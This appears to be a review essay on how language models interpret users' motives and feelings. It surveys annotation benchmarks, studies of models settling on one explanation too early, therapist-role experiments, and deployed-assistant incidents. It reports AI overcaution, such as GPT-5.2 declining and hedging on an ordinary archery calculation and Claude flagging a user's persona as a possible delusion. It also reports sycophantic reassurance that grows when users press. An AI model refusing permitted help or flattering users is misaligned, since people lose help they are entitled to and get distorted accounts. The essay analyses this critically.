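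Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty, but Galat and Rizoiu's results show that this works poorly for rare labels. They ran a "council" of Gemini 2.5 agents, which proposed labels and argued for them, three times. The council was right 73% of the time when it gave the same answer in all three runs, compared with 39% when its answers varied. But for messages that annotators had placed in levels 1 to 6 or under "Needs More Information", its consistent answers were wrong between 59% and 80% of the time, depending on the label, compared with only 9% for high-adaptive messages. The council was consistent on the rare cases largely because it kept giving the common answer.

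More text did not make the council more accurate. The messages it mislabeled averaged 23 words, compared with 17 for those it labeled correctly. Its accuracy on action-level messages fell from 100% early in conversations to 16% late in them. Galat and Rizoiu suggest that the council took long, detailed accounts as a sign of mature reflection, when describing hardship in detail but without feeling can be a sign of an obsessional defense. Long messages may also be harder to label because they can contain several defenses, and the annotators had to choose one. An assistant can't assume that its readings of a user improve as the user types more.

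### The tool behind the labels

While labeling the full corpus, the annotators saw recommendations from DMRS Co-Pilot, a system Na and colleagues built with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The system first infers what may be troubling the person, then checks the message against all 150 descriptive items in the scales, examines the evidence for each item that seems relevant, and recommends two ranked labels.

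The two annotators worked independently, but both saw suggestions from the same tool, so some of their agreement may come from following Gemini. If both had accepted the tool's first suggestion on the same 40% of messages, they would have needed to agree on only 58% of the rest to reach 75% overall. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but the tool was already in use during the four practice rounds. Na and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that both annotators found its analysis helpful for 58% of messages in the first round and 67% in the last. Better shared guidelines probably explain much of the rise in kappa over those rounds, but growing reliance on the tool could explain some of it.

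Na and colleagues argue that the tool did not lead people to conform to its suggestions. In a separate study, a psychology doctoral student labeled 126 messages both with and without the tool, and rejected both of its recommendations 24% of the time. The tool also shows its evidence, which makes bad suggestions easier to spot. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who rejects a quarter of the suggestions may still accept others they would not have thought of alone. A better test would be to compare the student's two sets of labels to see how often the tool changed the student's labels.

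A professor of psychiatry and a doctoral student each rated 45 of the tool's analyses on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.62 for supporting evidence, 4.44 for clinical plausibility and 4.40 for insight, all slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The two reviewers also disagreed widely about whether the interpretations of short messages were clinically plausible. Their plausibility ratings differed by 2.22 points on average and fell within one point of each other for 38% of the analyses. Ratings picked at random from 1 to 7 would differ by 2.29 points on average and fall within one point of each other 39% of the time. The disagreement would be less serious if one reviewer was harsher but both ranked the analyses in a similar order. Their insight ratings were somewhat closer, differing by 1.87 points on average.

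If the tool influenced the labels, Gemini models may have an advantage on the benchmark because they would be graded partly against their own suggestions. Any such advantage was probably small. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the zero-shot models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slightly higher macro-F1, and the winning system used no Gemini model.

Researchers split the data by message, which is a clearer problem for fine-tuned models. Galat and Rizoiu point out that every conversation in the test set also has messages in the training set. When their council could look up labeled examples from the same conversation, its accuracy on practice data rose from 65% to 97.7%. They blocked such lookups in their final system, but a model fine-tuned on the training set has still learned from other labeled messages by the same people. An assistant has no expert labels for its user's messages, so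 its accuracy with a new user could be lower than in the competition.

### Agreement with annotators and the truth about a person

A perfect score on PsyDefConv would mean only that a model agreed with the consensus of two annotators. Nobody asked the people who wrote the messages whether the labels fit, and it is too late to find out what they did next. Steigerwald and colleagues also describe the conversations as simulated. To the extent that a crowdworker was playing a part, the label describes a character, and the words may not reflect any hidden feeling.

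The task is also easier in one respect than inferring that a user is afraid of failing, because a model only has to name a level, not a motive. The best system's 70% accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't measure how accurately models infer particular motives.

A stronger test would compare a model's interpretation of a text with a measure taken from its writer. Researchers could ask people to complete the DMRS self-report questionnaire, collect their messages over several weeks, and have a model estimate their defensive functioning from the messages alone. The questionnaire would have errors too, but they would be largely independent of those made by the annotators and Gemini. If the model predicted the answers well, its estimates would therefore reflect something about the writers themselves.

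## How models explain ambiguous behavior and respond as counselors

A labeling test requires a model to choose from a fixed list. When someone asks an assistant about a cold supervisor or a breakup, the model answers in free text and may offer an explanation, ask a question or leave the matter open. Researchers have studied how models respond in such cases by giving them the same ambiguous situations and by having them act as therapists.

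### One favored explanation, politely hedged

Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 prompts about situations that nobody could resolve from the description alone, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. In March 2025 they sent each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, with an instruction to help someone interpret an ambiguous situation. By their count, only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) preserved uncertainty, and the rest showed some form of interpretive closure.

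To meet the strict standard, a reply had to acknowledge that the matter was unclear, avoid settling on one interpretation, and give no advice that assumed one. Only 29 replies (40%) openly broke the second rule by giving a single account of what had happened or what someone meant. In one prompt, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again", although she may have laughed out of politeness.

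Far more replies, 63 of the 72, used words like "maybe" or "it seems" but still favored one interpretation. Claude did this most, in 22 of its 24 replies. This hedging makes a reply sound cautious without keeping other possibilities open. For example, a reply might begin "Maybe she's just shy" and then spend three paragraphs on how to make a shy person comfortable. A user who followed that advice would act as if she were shy, despite the "maybe". To preserve the uncertainty, the model would have to mention another explanation that fits, such as a lack of interest, and avoid basing the rest of the reply on the first one.

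Advice that presupposed an interpretation also appeared in 63 replies. This is the most debatable part of the count. In one prompt, a friend had not repaid money, and the user wondered whether the friend had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned toward one answer and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". Yuan and colleagues count this as closure because it treats the problem as awkwardness the friends can repair. But a gentle conversation is reasonable advice whether or not the friend forgot. If many of the 63 replies contained advice like this, the 87.5% figure overstates how often models committed to a motive.

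The published counts are also inconsistent. Claude gave 22 replies with hedged closure, GPT gave 23 with presumptive advice, and Gemini gave 24. That makes at least 69 replies with some form of closure, which leaves at most 3 without any, not 9. The first author did all the coding, and the paper reports no inter-rater agreement, so it is hard to know how a second reader would have categorized the replies. It is safer to conclude that few replies left the question open than to rely on an exact percentage.

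Flattery doesn't fully explain the pattern. Models built on the user's hunch in 13 of 36 replies when the user told the story in the first person, and in 7 of 36 when the prompt described the same kind of situation from outside. But in 3 first-person and 6 third-person replies, they replaced the hunch with a different, equally confident explanation, which flattery alone would be unlikely to produce.

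### What changes when the user mentions depression

Fong and colleagues ran a much larger test, MentalLoom, published in October 2026, with 604 invented episodes of about 25 to 50 words each. In one, the narrator shares some news, and a friend, Sarah, says in a flat voice that the narrator should be proud, then turns back to her drink. Every episode had to support both a friendly and an unfriendly reading of the other person's attitude.

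The eight models in the study all have downloadable weights and include Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model received every episode in three versions. In one, the user said nothing about their mental state. In the other two, the user first described symptoms of either depression, such as poor sleep and little enjoyment, or social anxiety, such as avoiding strangers. Each model first had to list as many plausible explanations of the other person's behavior as it could.

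Without a disclosure, 30.5% of the explanations were negative. This rose to 38.9% when the user mentioned depression and to 33.6% with social anxiety. The share implying that the other person saw the user positively also rose, from 18.2% to 20.7% with depression and 21.3% with social anxiety.

The scoring rules allow one kind of explanation to produce both of these changes, even though they seem contradictory. An explanation counts as negative if it mentions anyone's distress, so "She was stressed but wanted to help you" is negative even though it reflects well on the user. A model that responds to a depressed user by talking more about the other person's stress or tiredness will score as more negative without being harsher on the user.

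Even so, the user's mood is poor evidence about Sarah. Her behavior didn't change, and nothing in the episode shows whether she knew how the user felt. The models changed their explanations of her behavior because of the user's mood, some much more than others. Negative explanations from Qwen3-8B rose from 22.7% to 39.2% when the user mentioned depression, while those from DeepSeek-V3.1 rose only from 34.6% to 38.2%. Not every model was kinder to the user, either. Llama 3.3 and both Mistral models gave slightly more explanations that reflected badly on the user after either disclosure.

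### Asking again about the same event

The simulated user then returned to the episode three times without adding any facts. The table gives the average certainty of the eight models' explanations when the user had said nothing about their mental state.

| What the user asks | "Possible" | "Likely" | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| For as many plausible explanations as the model can think of | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
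| What explains the behavior, because the user keeps replaying it | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| The same, because the user still feels unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| The same, because the user needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Nearly all of the increase in certainty was from "possible" to "likely", and high certainty ended at the level where it began. Certainty rose most at the second request, when the user asked what the model thought instead of asking for a list. It then fell at the third request, which would not be expected if repetition alone were raising it. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the pattern, since a list contains possibilities and a request for a clear answer asks the model to commit.

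In a better comparison, Fong and colleagues also gave the models the final request without the earlier turns. Answers after the full conversation were more certain and more favorable to the user. The final request was worded identically in both cases, so the earlier turns must have made some difference. The models may have treated the user's return to the subject as a sign that their caution had been unwelcome.

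The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The rate of high-certainty explanations rose from 2.5% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% for Nemotron-3-Super. None of the other six models exceeded 2.2% in the final answer. Someone who keeps asking about the same event could therefore get firm conclusions from one model but keep getting a list of possibilities from another.

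Over the four turns, the models' replies became more reassuring to a greater degree than they became more certain. Without any disclosure, explanations that reflected well on the user rose from 18% to 37%. For users who had mentioned social anxiety, they reached 45%. The share of replies that acknowledged the user's feelings rose from almost zero to about two-thirds. That is appropriate for someone who says they can't stop thinking about something, but a model can do it without telling them that Sarah meant well.

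Fong and colleagues combine reassurance and certainty in one score. Each explanation gets a value v of 1 if it reflects well on the user, −1 if it reflects badly and 0 if it does neither. It also gets a weight c of 1/3 for "possible", 2/3 for "likely" and 1 for high certainty. The score for a reply with N explanations is

(v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + v_N c_N) / N

A reply that offers two explanations, "she was probably proud of you" (2/3) and "she may have been jealous of you" (−1/3), scores the average of the two, 1/6, or about 17%. The average across replies rose from 3.8% to 17.7% without a disclosure and from 5.2% to 23.4% when the user disclosed social anxiety. The score can rise because a model gives more favorable explanations or states the same ones more firmly, and both happened here.

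### Why 87.5% and 5% can both be right

Yuan and colleagues found closure in 87.5% of replies, while fewer than 5% of the explanations in MentalLoom's first turn expressed high certainty. These results are compatible because a reply can count as closure without containing a high-certainty explanation. For example, a reply might say "She's probably interested, though she may just have been polite" and then give advice on asking her out. Yuan and colleagues would count this as closure because the advice assumes that she is interested. Under MentalLoom's rules, the reply would contain one "likely" explanation and one "possible" one, and the advice would not be counted.

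The studies also made different requests. A model is more likely to settle on one answer when asked to interpret a situation than when asked for many explanations. MentalLoom's second request is closer to what Yuan and colleagues asked, and about 46% of the explanations it produced were "likely" or highly certain. If each reply contained one favored explanation and one alternative, only half of all explanations would be favored, even though every reply favored one. Fong and colleagues don't report how many replies favored an explanation, but their figures are compatible with a high rate of closure.

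The coding also differs, because one person judged the 72 replies, whereas another language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored the explanations in MentalLoom. Two psychologists checked a sample of the model's work and agreed well with it (a kappa of 0.82 for the categories), so MentalLoom's labels are better supported. However, they measure something narrower, because a model can steer a user toward one conclusion through advice without using confident language.

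The researchers chose situations with no known answer, so the two percentages measure how far models committed themselves, not how often they were wrong.

Both studies are also mainly about other people's motives. Some of Yuan and colleagues' prompts invited claims about the user, including one that ended "Am I overthinking this?", but they didn't count those claims separately. MentalLoom has no label for telling an anxious user that anxiety has distorted their view. The studies therefore give only indirect evidence about a remark like "You are afraid of failing". They make it plausible that a model would settle on one motive from a few sentences if the user asked for an explanation.

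### Guessing at a goal instead of asking

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested models on hidden goals that have a correct answer. They describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer wants it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The customer left out part of the goal because they assumed the chatbot knew it.

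The experiment used 500 formal planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing a planetary rover. A simulated person wanted two to six things, but the researchers gave a robot only some of these as goals. The tested model received the robot's goals and the plan the person had in mind, and had to name everything the person wanted.

None of the models asked a question, which isn't very surprising because the prompt told them to name the goals. Their guesses were also poor. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover puzzles. It identified the complete hidden set in 56% of those puzzles, but in only 15% of the satellite puzzles. Models also added goals that the person didn't have, as Mistral-Small did in 82% of its answers to the block puzzles.

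Sikes and Sreedharan then instructed the models to ask questions, which another language model that knew the goals answered. This helped on some puzzles. Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. The share of answers with an invented goal also rose after asking, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen, averaged across the puzzles.

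The quality of the answers may be partly to blame. The simulated person sometimes listed every goal, which made the task trivial, and sometimes mixed false statements into a correct reply. A real user usually knows more about what she wants than the simulated one did. The puzzles also differ greatly from a conversation about feelings. Still, the invented goals suggest that asking a question isn't enough. When an assistant asks what is making the promotion difficult and the user says "the hours", asking hasn't helped if the assistant then adds a fear of failing.

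### Models in the therapist's role

Models can ask a lot of questions when they act as counselors. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, a digital health company, compared three models with human clinicians. They sorted what each said into ten therapeutic "moves": asking questions, showing understanding, interpreting, challenging, setting goals, planning actions, building skills, explaining psychology, supporting change and checking how the therapy itself is going. A turn counts as an interpretation if the therapist offers their own hypothesis about meaning, function, cause or pattern, such as "I wonder if withdrawing protects you from the rejection you expect."

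Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra played the therapist in two settings. In the first, a model read a transcript of a human therapy session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the second, it led an entire session with a patient played by another model. A classifier built on a DeepSeek model then labeled every turn. The table shows the share of turns containing each of five moves, averaged over the three models. A turn could contain more than one move.

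| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing the clinicians' sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Showing understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpreting | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Building skills | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Explaining psychology | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The models interpreted about half as often as the clinicians when they worked from the same conversations, but about four times as often when they led their own sessions. At that higher rate, a model would make nearly six interpretations over 40 turns, compared with one or two from a clinician.

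The first comparison is fairer because the patient and the moment are the same, but it is less informative about everyday use, where people don't supply a human therapist's earlier turns for the model to imitate. Baldo and colleagues found that models often carried on what a clinician had started. For example, they continued a breathing exercise or role-play already under way but hardly ever began one. The models may also have imitated the clinicians' restraint about interpretation.

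The second comparison has more possible explanations. The prompt told the models to "go deep" when a topic came up, explore underlying emotions and connect what the patient said to patterns. The simulated patients had instructions to keep talking for at least 40 messages and to relate each topic to their emotions and relationships. The models therefore had instructions that encouraged interpretation and plenty of material to interpret.

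The clinicians' figure of 3.4% may also be unusually low. Their sessions came from cognitive and behavioral therapies, and psychodynamic therapists would probably interpret more. The sessions were also spoken, so they included many short turns such as "right" or "okay", which the coding manual counts as showing understanding. These turns add to the total and so lower the percentage that contain an interpretation. A model that types one full reply at a time produces few of them.

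### What counts as an interpretation

The numbers also depend on recognizing interpretations, which experts found difficult. Five licensed psychologists trained on the coding manual and then independently labeled 55 transcripts. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.710 for asking questions and 0.652 for showing understanding, but only 0.454 for interpreting and 0.335 for challenging.

Showing understanding is easy to confuse with interpreting. The manual gives "You felt trapped and overwhelmed, and then you shut down" as an example of showing understanding. "You shut down because you felt trapped" adds a cause, which makes it an interpretation unless the patient has already said so, perhaps twenty minutes earlier. The psychologists also agreed less about complete sets of labels in the sessions led by a model (0.522) than in the human ones (0.627), so the labels are least reliable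 where interpretations seemed most common.

Disagreement like this makes the exact ratio doubtful, but it is less likely to have created the whole gap between 3.4% and 14.3%, because the classifier followed the same rules for both kinds of session and was told to omit the interpretation label when unsure. The classifier also agreed with the psychologists slightly better than they agreed with each other.

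Baldo and colleagues set out to describe what models do, without judging whether it is good. They didn't test whether any interpretation was correct, so a model that interprets often could also be right often. Under their manual, though, a therapist should not interpret when there is too little context or present speculation as fact, and should invite the patient to say if the idea doesn't fit. The request for a promotion note gives too little context to meet the first of these conditions.

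The researchers also tried to make the models behave more like clinicians by turning the ten moves into tools and requiring a model to choose at least one before each reply. This roughly halved the average difference between the models' mix of moves and the clinicians'. Questions fell from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns when models continued human sessions, but interpretations stayed at 14.3% when the models led their own sessions. A developer who looked only at the average could miss that this part of the problem hadn't changed.

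A reply made up only of questions can still contain assumptions about the client. In one human session, a client agreed to return to the problem of setting pay rates after avoiding it, and the clinician started an exercise in imagining the moment. Sixteen of 18 model replies consisted only of questions. One of these replies included a question about the worst that could happen "in terms of what people think of you", which presupposes that the client fears other people's opinions. Earlier parts of the session may have justified that assumption. Without such support, a question like this attributes a motive as surely as a statement does, and it is harder to dispute because the client has to reject the premise before answering.

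### Matching a label and responding to a person

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, tested whether models could recognize ruptures, or strains in a therapeutic relationship, and respond to them well. They wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each based on a clinical manual and designed to illustrate one or two of 14 kinds of rupture. One kind is denial, which the manual describes partly as "denying a feeling state that is manifestly evident". They tested ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking. Twenty-two human experts, all clinicians or clinical trainees, each judged seven conversations.

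The models matched the intended labels exactly in 90.5% to 100% of conversations, and the experts did so in 55.8% of their answers. On six broader categories, the models scored 100% and the experts 73.4%.

This striking result mostly reflects the models' ability to apply definitions. Their prompt defined every label, and the researchers had written the conversations to fit those definitions. Experts who already knew the rating system matched the broad categories more often than those who didn't (80.2% compared with 63.5%), while years of clinical experience made no clear difference. The answer key may also be wrong in places. In one conversation meant to show defensiveness, all seven experts chose "minimal response" instead.

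The denial case is especially artificial. In an invented conversation, the writer can decide that the user is upset and then have the user say "I'm fine", which guarantees that the label is correct. An actual user who types "I'm fine" may be fine. This difference may help explain why models did so well here and so much worse on the defense labels in PsyDefConv, where the people writing the messages weren't trying to illustrate a category.

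The experts were more cautious about what the text could support. One pointed out that short answers might indicate disengagement or just be the client's usual style. Another said that a client who called a fight with her sister funny might have been sarcastic. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the models' explanations, which quoted a phrase and attached a label without expressing doubt. The instructions partly explain the contrast, because the prompt limited the models to one sentence per label and forbade other comments, while the experts could talk for as long as they liked.

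The models did worse when they wrote the chatbot's next reply. The experts rated these replies 2.99 out of 5 on average, with no reliable overall difference between the three models. Several experts complained that the replies assumed feelings instead of asking about them. One objected that a reply "just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain". Another said that an attempt to validate the client's feelings "might be really off".

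Lee and colleagues don't report how many experts made this complaint or how many replies it applied to. Other experts praised the models for validating feelings, and some thought the replies were a reasonable first step. The average rating is also hard to interpret because the experts didn't rate replies written by other clinicians for comparison. They also knew the replies came from AI, which eight of the 22 viewed negatively as a counseling tool.

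The task itself may have encouraged the models to assume that patients were being defensive. The models had to choose one of ten strategies for repairing a rupture, and one of these was to validate the patient's defensive posture, which presupposes that the patient has one. ChatGPT chose it in 10 of the 21 conversations. The experts often used it too, but they could combine it with other strategies and usually described validation as a first step before exploring what was wrong. One said she would begin by asking, "What's going on? What are you feeling today?"

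## What has been seen in deployed assistants

Most of the model studies so far used prompts or conversations invented by researchers, but daily users of assistants have complained about similar behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, made unwarranted assumptions. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.3 Instant and published answers from both side by side.

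### OpenAI's two examples

When a user asked about finding love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 said "you're not broken" and later added that none of its explanations meant the user was "unlovable", though the user had suggested neither.

OpenAI praised the new model, GPT-5.3, for dropping the opening reassurance, but its answer still contains much of it in other words. The answer opens by saying that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have "something wrong with them", and ends by calling the problem "Not a personal failure". It also claims, based on how the user discusses relationships, that they "tend to want" depth, respect, authenticity and an emotional connection, though OpenAI shows only an eight-word question from the user.

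GPT-5.3 may have had information beyond the question. The same answer mentions that the user is moving to New York soon, which isn't in the question, so the model either drew on earlier conversations or made it up. If it could see earlier conversations, its claim about what the user wants could have some basis. But almost everyone wants respect and emotional connection from a partner, so the user would probably agree with the list whether or not the model had learned anything about them.

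OpenAI classified the archery example as an unnecessary refusal rather than a tone problem. After declining to help with hitting a real target, GPT-5.2 asked whether the request was for a game, a story or learning physics, "or for real archery". Real archery was the most likely answer, since it is an ordinary sport, but the model treated it as risky. The question had little point because the model said it would give a "safe version" in either case.

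GPT-5.2 never accused the user of planning harm, but it would still have given a target archer less help because someone else might misuse the answer. GPT-5.3 asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind, which it needed for the calculation. It could do the calculation without knowing why the user wanted it.

OpenAI chose both examples, so they can't show how common the problem was or how much the new model reduced it. The company reports that GPT-5.3 made 22.5% fewer factual errors when it could search the web, measured on conversations that users had flagged for such errors. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for unwarranted assumptions.

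### What Anthropic told Claude to watch for

Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the instructions its Claude models receive at the start of every conversation on the company's website and apps. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic began telling Claude to look for signs of mental illness that users might not recognize in themselves. The table compares three versions of the prompts from Anthropic's *System Prompts*.

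| Model and date | What Claude should watch for | What Claude should do |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | No instruction about psychosis or mania | |
| Opus 4, July 31, 2025 | Signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or loss of attachment with reality, even if the conversation starts harmlessly | Avoid reinforcing the beliefs, and share concerns explicitly, "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing" |
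| Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | The same signs, and any other mental health issues that become clear as the conversation develops | Avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share concerns openly, and don't treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality |

The July instruction applies to someone who "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms, so Claude has to look for something the user may not know about. If Claude suspects that a user is losing touch with reality and the user disagrees, Claude could take the disagreement as another symptom, which is the problem Freud's critic raised about patients. The sentence about reasonable disagreements in the 2026 prompt guards against this, but the same prompt also widened what Claude looks for, from detachment from reality to "any mental health issues".

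In the fall of 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the July instruction as well. Their prompts also describe a "long conversation reminder", which Anthropic can attach to the end of a user's message because Claude may forget its instructions in a long exchange. The prompts don't include the reminder's text.

Users' complaints about the reminder are anecdotal. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece, describes people who read in Claude's visible reasoning that it had been instructed to stop calling their ideas valuable, look for flaws in their thinking and scan them for symptoms. The article's wording is hostile, but its description is plausible because Anthropic's July prompt has milder versions of all three instructions.

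Mary Vale describes her long-running relationship with a Claude persona in Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*. She writes that one night in September 2025, Claude dropped the persona, treated it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. In the morning she explained what the persona meant to her, and Claude agreed that it had been wrong and apologized.

The apology doesn't show that Claude had been wrong, because models often concede when users object. Readers also can't tell from Vale's account how she seemed that night. She names the model as Sonnet 4.5, but she published her first account on September 10, before the September 29 date in that model's official identifier. Still, if her account is broadly right, Claude told a vulnerable person in the middle of the night that something important to her might be a symptom, then withdrew the claim a few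 hours later because she had described the same thing differently.

Codependent AI also reports, second-hand, that Anthropic softened the reminder after a petition. Outsiders can't easily check this because the published prompts don't include all of Claude's instructions, as Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, it described detailed rules that were not in its published prompt.

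Milder complaints continued in 2026. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to bed, and that nobody seemed to fully understand why. If Claude says this to a user at two in the afternoon, it has made a small error by wrongly attributing tiredness to them. The posts show that this happens, but not how often across the enormous number of conversations people have with Claude.

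### Missed distress and encouraged delusions

Developers have strong reasons not to respond to these complaints by telling models to ignore signs of distress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes lawsuits in the United States against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which allege that assistants reinforced delusions, encouraged emotional dependency or contributed to several users' deaths. The paper also cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

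Doctors have begun to publish cases too. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. One case can't show that the chatbot caused the illness, and Pierre and colleagues say it is generally unclear whether chatbots bring on new psychosis or worsen existing problems. The paper's title closely resembles "you're not broken". Telling users that nothing is wrong with them is also a claim about their minds, and it can be more dangerous than falsely telling them that something is wrong.

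Stanford researchers studied logs of harmful chatbot conversations and found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 82 in which they discussed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots responded inconsistently. The users had stated these thoughts openly, so a chatbot did not need to guess at anything hidden to respond well.

Distress that a user reveals a little at a time is harder to handle. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* tests this with nine scenarios, written with mental health support workers, in which the details should cause concern only when considered together. To notice the problem, an assistant has to combine remarks that are innocent on their own, and the same habit can lead it to read a fear of failing into a request for a note. But an assistant that suspects distress can ask how the user is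 doing, or mention where to find help, before it has enough evidence to say what the user feels.

### Rare crises and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users send messages indicating psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% a week express suicidal thoughts, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post about the company's mitigation measures. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

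With the same percentages, even an accurate detector would probably raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 700 of every million users have psychosis or mania, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Per million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and nearly 10,000 wrongly, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 1,600 unaffected users.

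OpenAI's estimates count what its tools detected, and the true rates are probably higher. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* points out that psychosis and mania are at least ten times as common in the general population, so either the tools miss many cases or most people with these conditions don't reveal them to ChatGPT. Even if the true rate were 0.7%, the same detector would be wrong about 61% of the people it flagged.

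*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects that, for three automated filters, a smaller share of alarms would be correct as crisis messages become rarer. One part of the filter it introduces sorts messages by type of crisis. In a test on 898 examples, it assigned a category that didn't apply 82 times and missed one that did 43 times. The examples came from a dataset built for testing crisis detection. Crises are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false positives would make up a larger share of the alarms there.

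Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the assistant does when it raises one. Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines. The model is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide too. The banner may irritate a novelist, but it contains no claim about the novelist's state of mind. Telling the same novelist "You seem to be losing touch with reality" would be a serious mistake, so the assistant needs much better evidence before saying it.

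Anthropic has also found that pushing back against users has a drawback. It gave its models old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been too agreeable, and checked whether the new models changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which in testing could "sometimes feel excessive to the user", and it reduced this tendency in Opus. The percentages don't measure how often a model was wrong about a user, but a developer who adjusts this tendency to stop a model from agreeing too much may cause it to push back too much, or the reverse.

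### Verdicts about people who aren't there

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers the broader risk that an assistant will distort what users believe, value or do. It analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

Claude models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks. In reality distortion, a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, users hand their moral judgments to the assistant, and in action distortion, they hand over personal decisions or actions. Other steps grouped and summarized similar conversations. More than 95% of the ratings were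 within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every mild case as moderate would meet it.

Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risks were concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

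When conversations with Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, the distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. This usually happened because Claude agreed with what the user already believed. Less often, it offered a diagnosis, such as "he is clearly a narcissist". When users asked for moral judgments, Claude most often judged someone's character. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "manipulative", "toxic" or "cowardly" and told users to leave them. These phrases come from a model's summaries, which illustrate the conversations but don't quote them exactly.

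These findings resemble what Yuan and colleagues saw when models explained the behavior of a cold supervisor or a silent date, but here the users were real and, according to the summaries, some ended relationships on the basis of Claude's judgments. Those judgments may have been right, since a partner described as abusive may well be abusive. The researchers had no way to check, so they rated the potential for distortion. But Claude had heard only one side, and users rarely pushed back.

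Users also tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations judged moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The researchers didn't separately report approval of verdicts about other people. The thumbs-up ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have been approving of something else Claude said.

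Anthropic's training may not correct for this. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorted answers, then scored 32 replies to each with a preference model, which is used to score answers during training. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common distorted answers were. Developers who want fewer such verdicts would have to train against them specifically.

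### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match it. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it updated in October 2025 to improve how its models handle mental health concerns. Anthropic's more specific system prompts and OpenAI's account of what it changed in March show what each company lets its models assume about users.

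The 2025 prompts for Opus 4 told Claude to assume a legal and legitimate purpose when a message was ambiguous, but to decline without speculating about innocent explanations if a person seemed to have "questionable intentions". An archer's request, for example, could fall under either rule. The April 2026 prompt is stricter about sexual content involving children, and tells Claude not to add assumptions that make a request seem safer than it is. Anthropic accepts more false suspicion in this area to avoid missing a real case, which is defensible because the victim would be a child. OpenAI took the opposite approach for ordinary requests, asking its new model to answer directly and drop "overly defensive or moralizing preambles".

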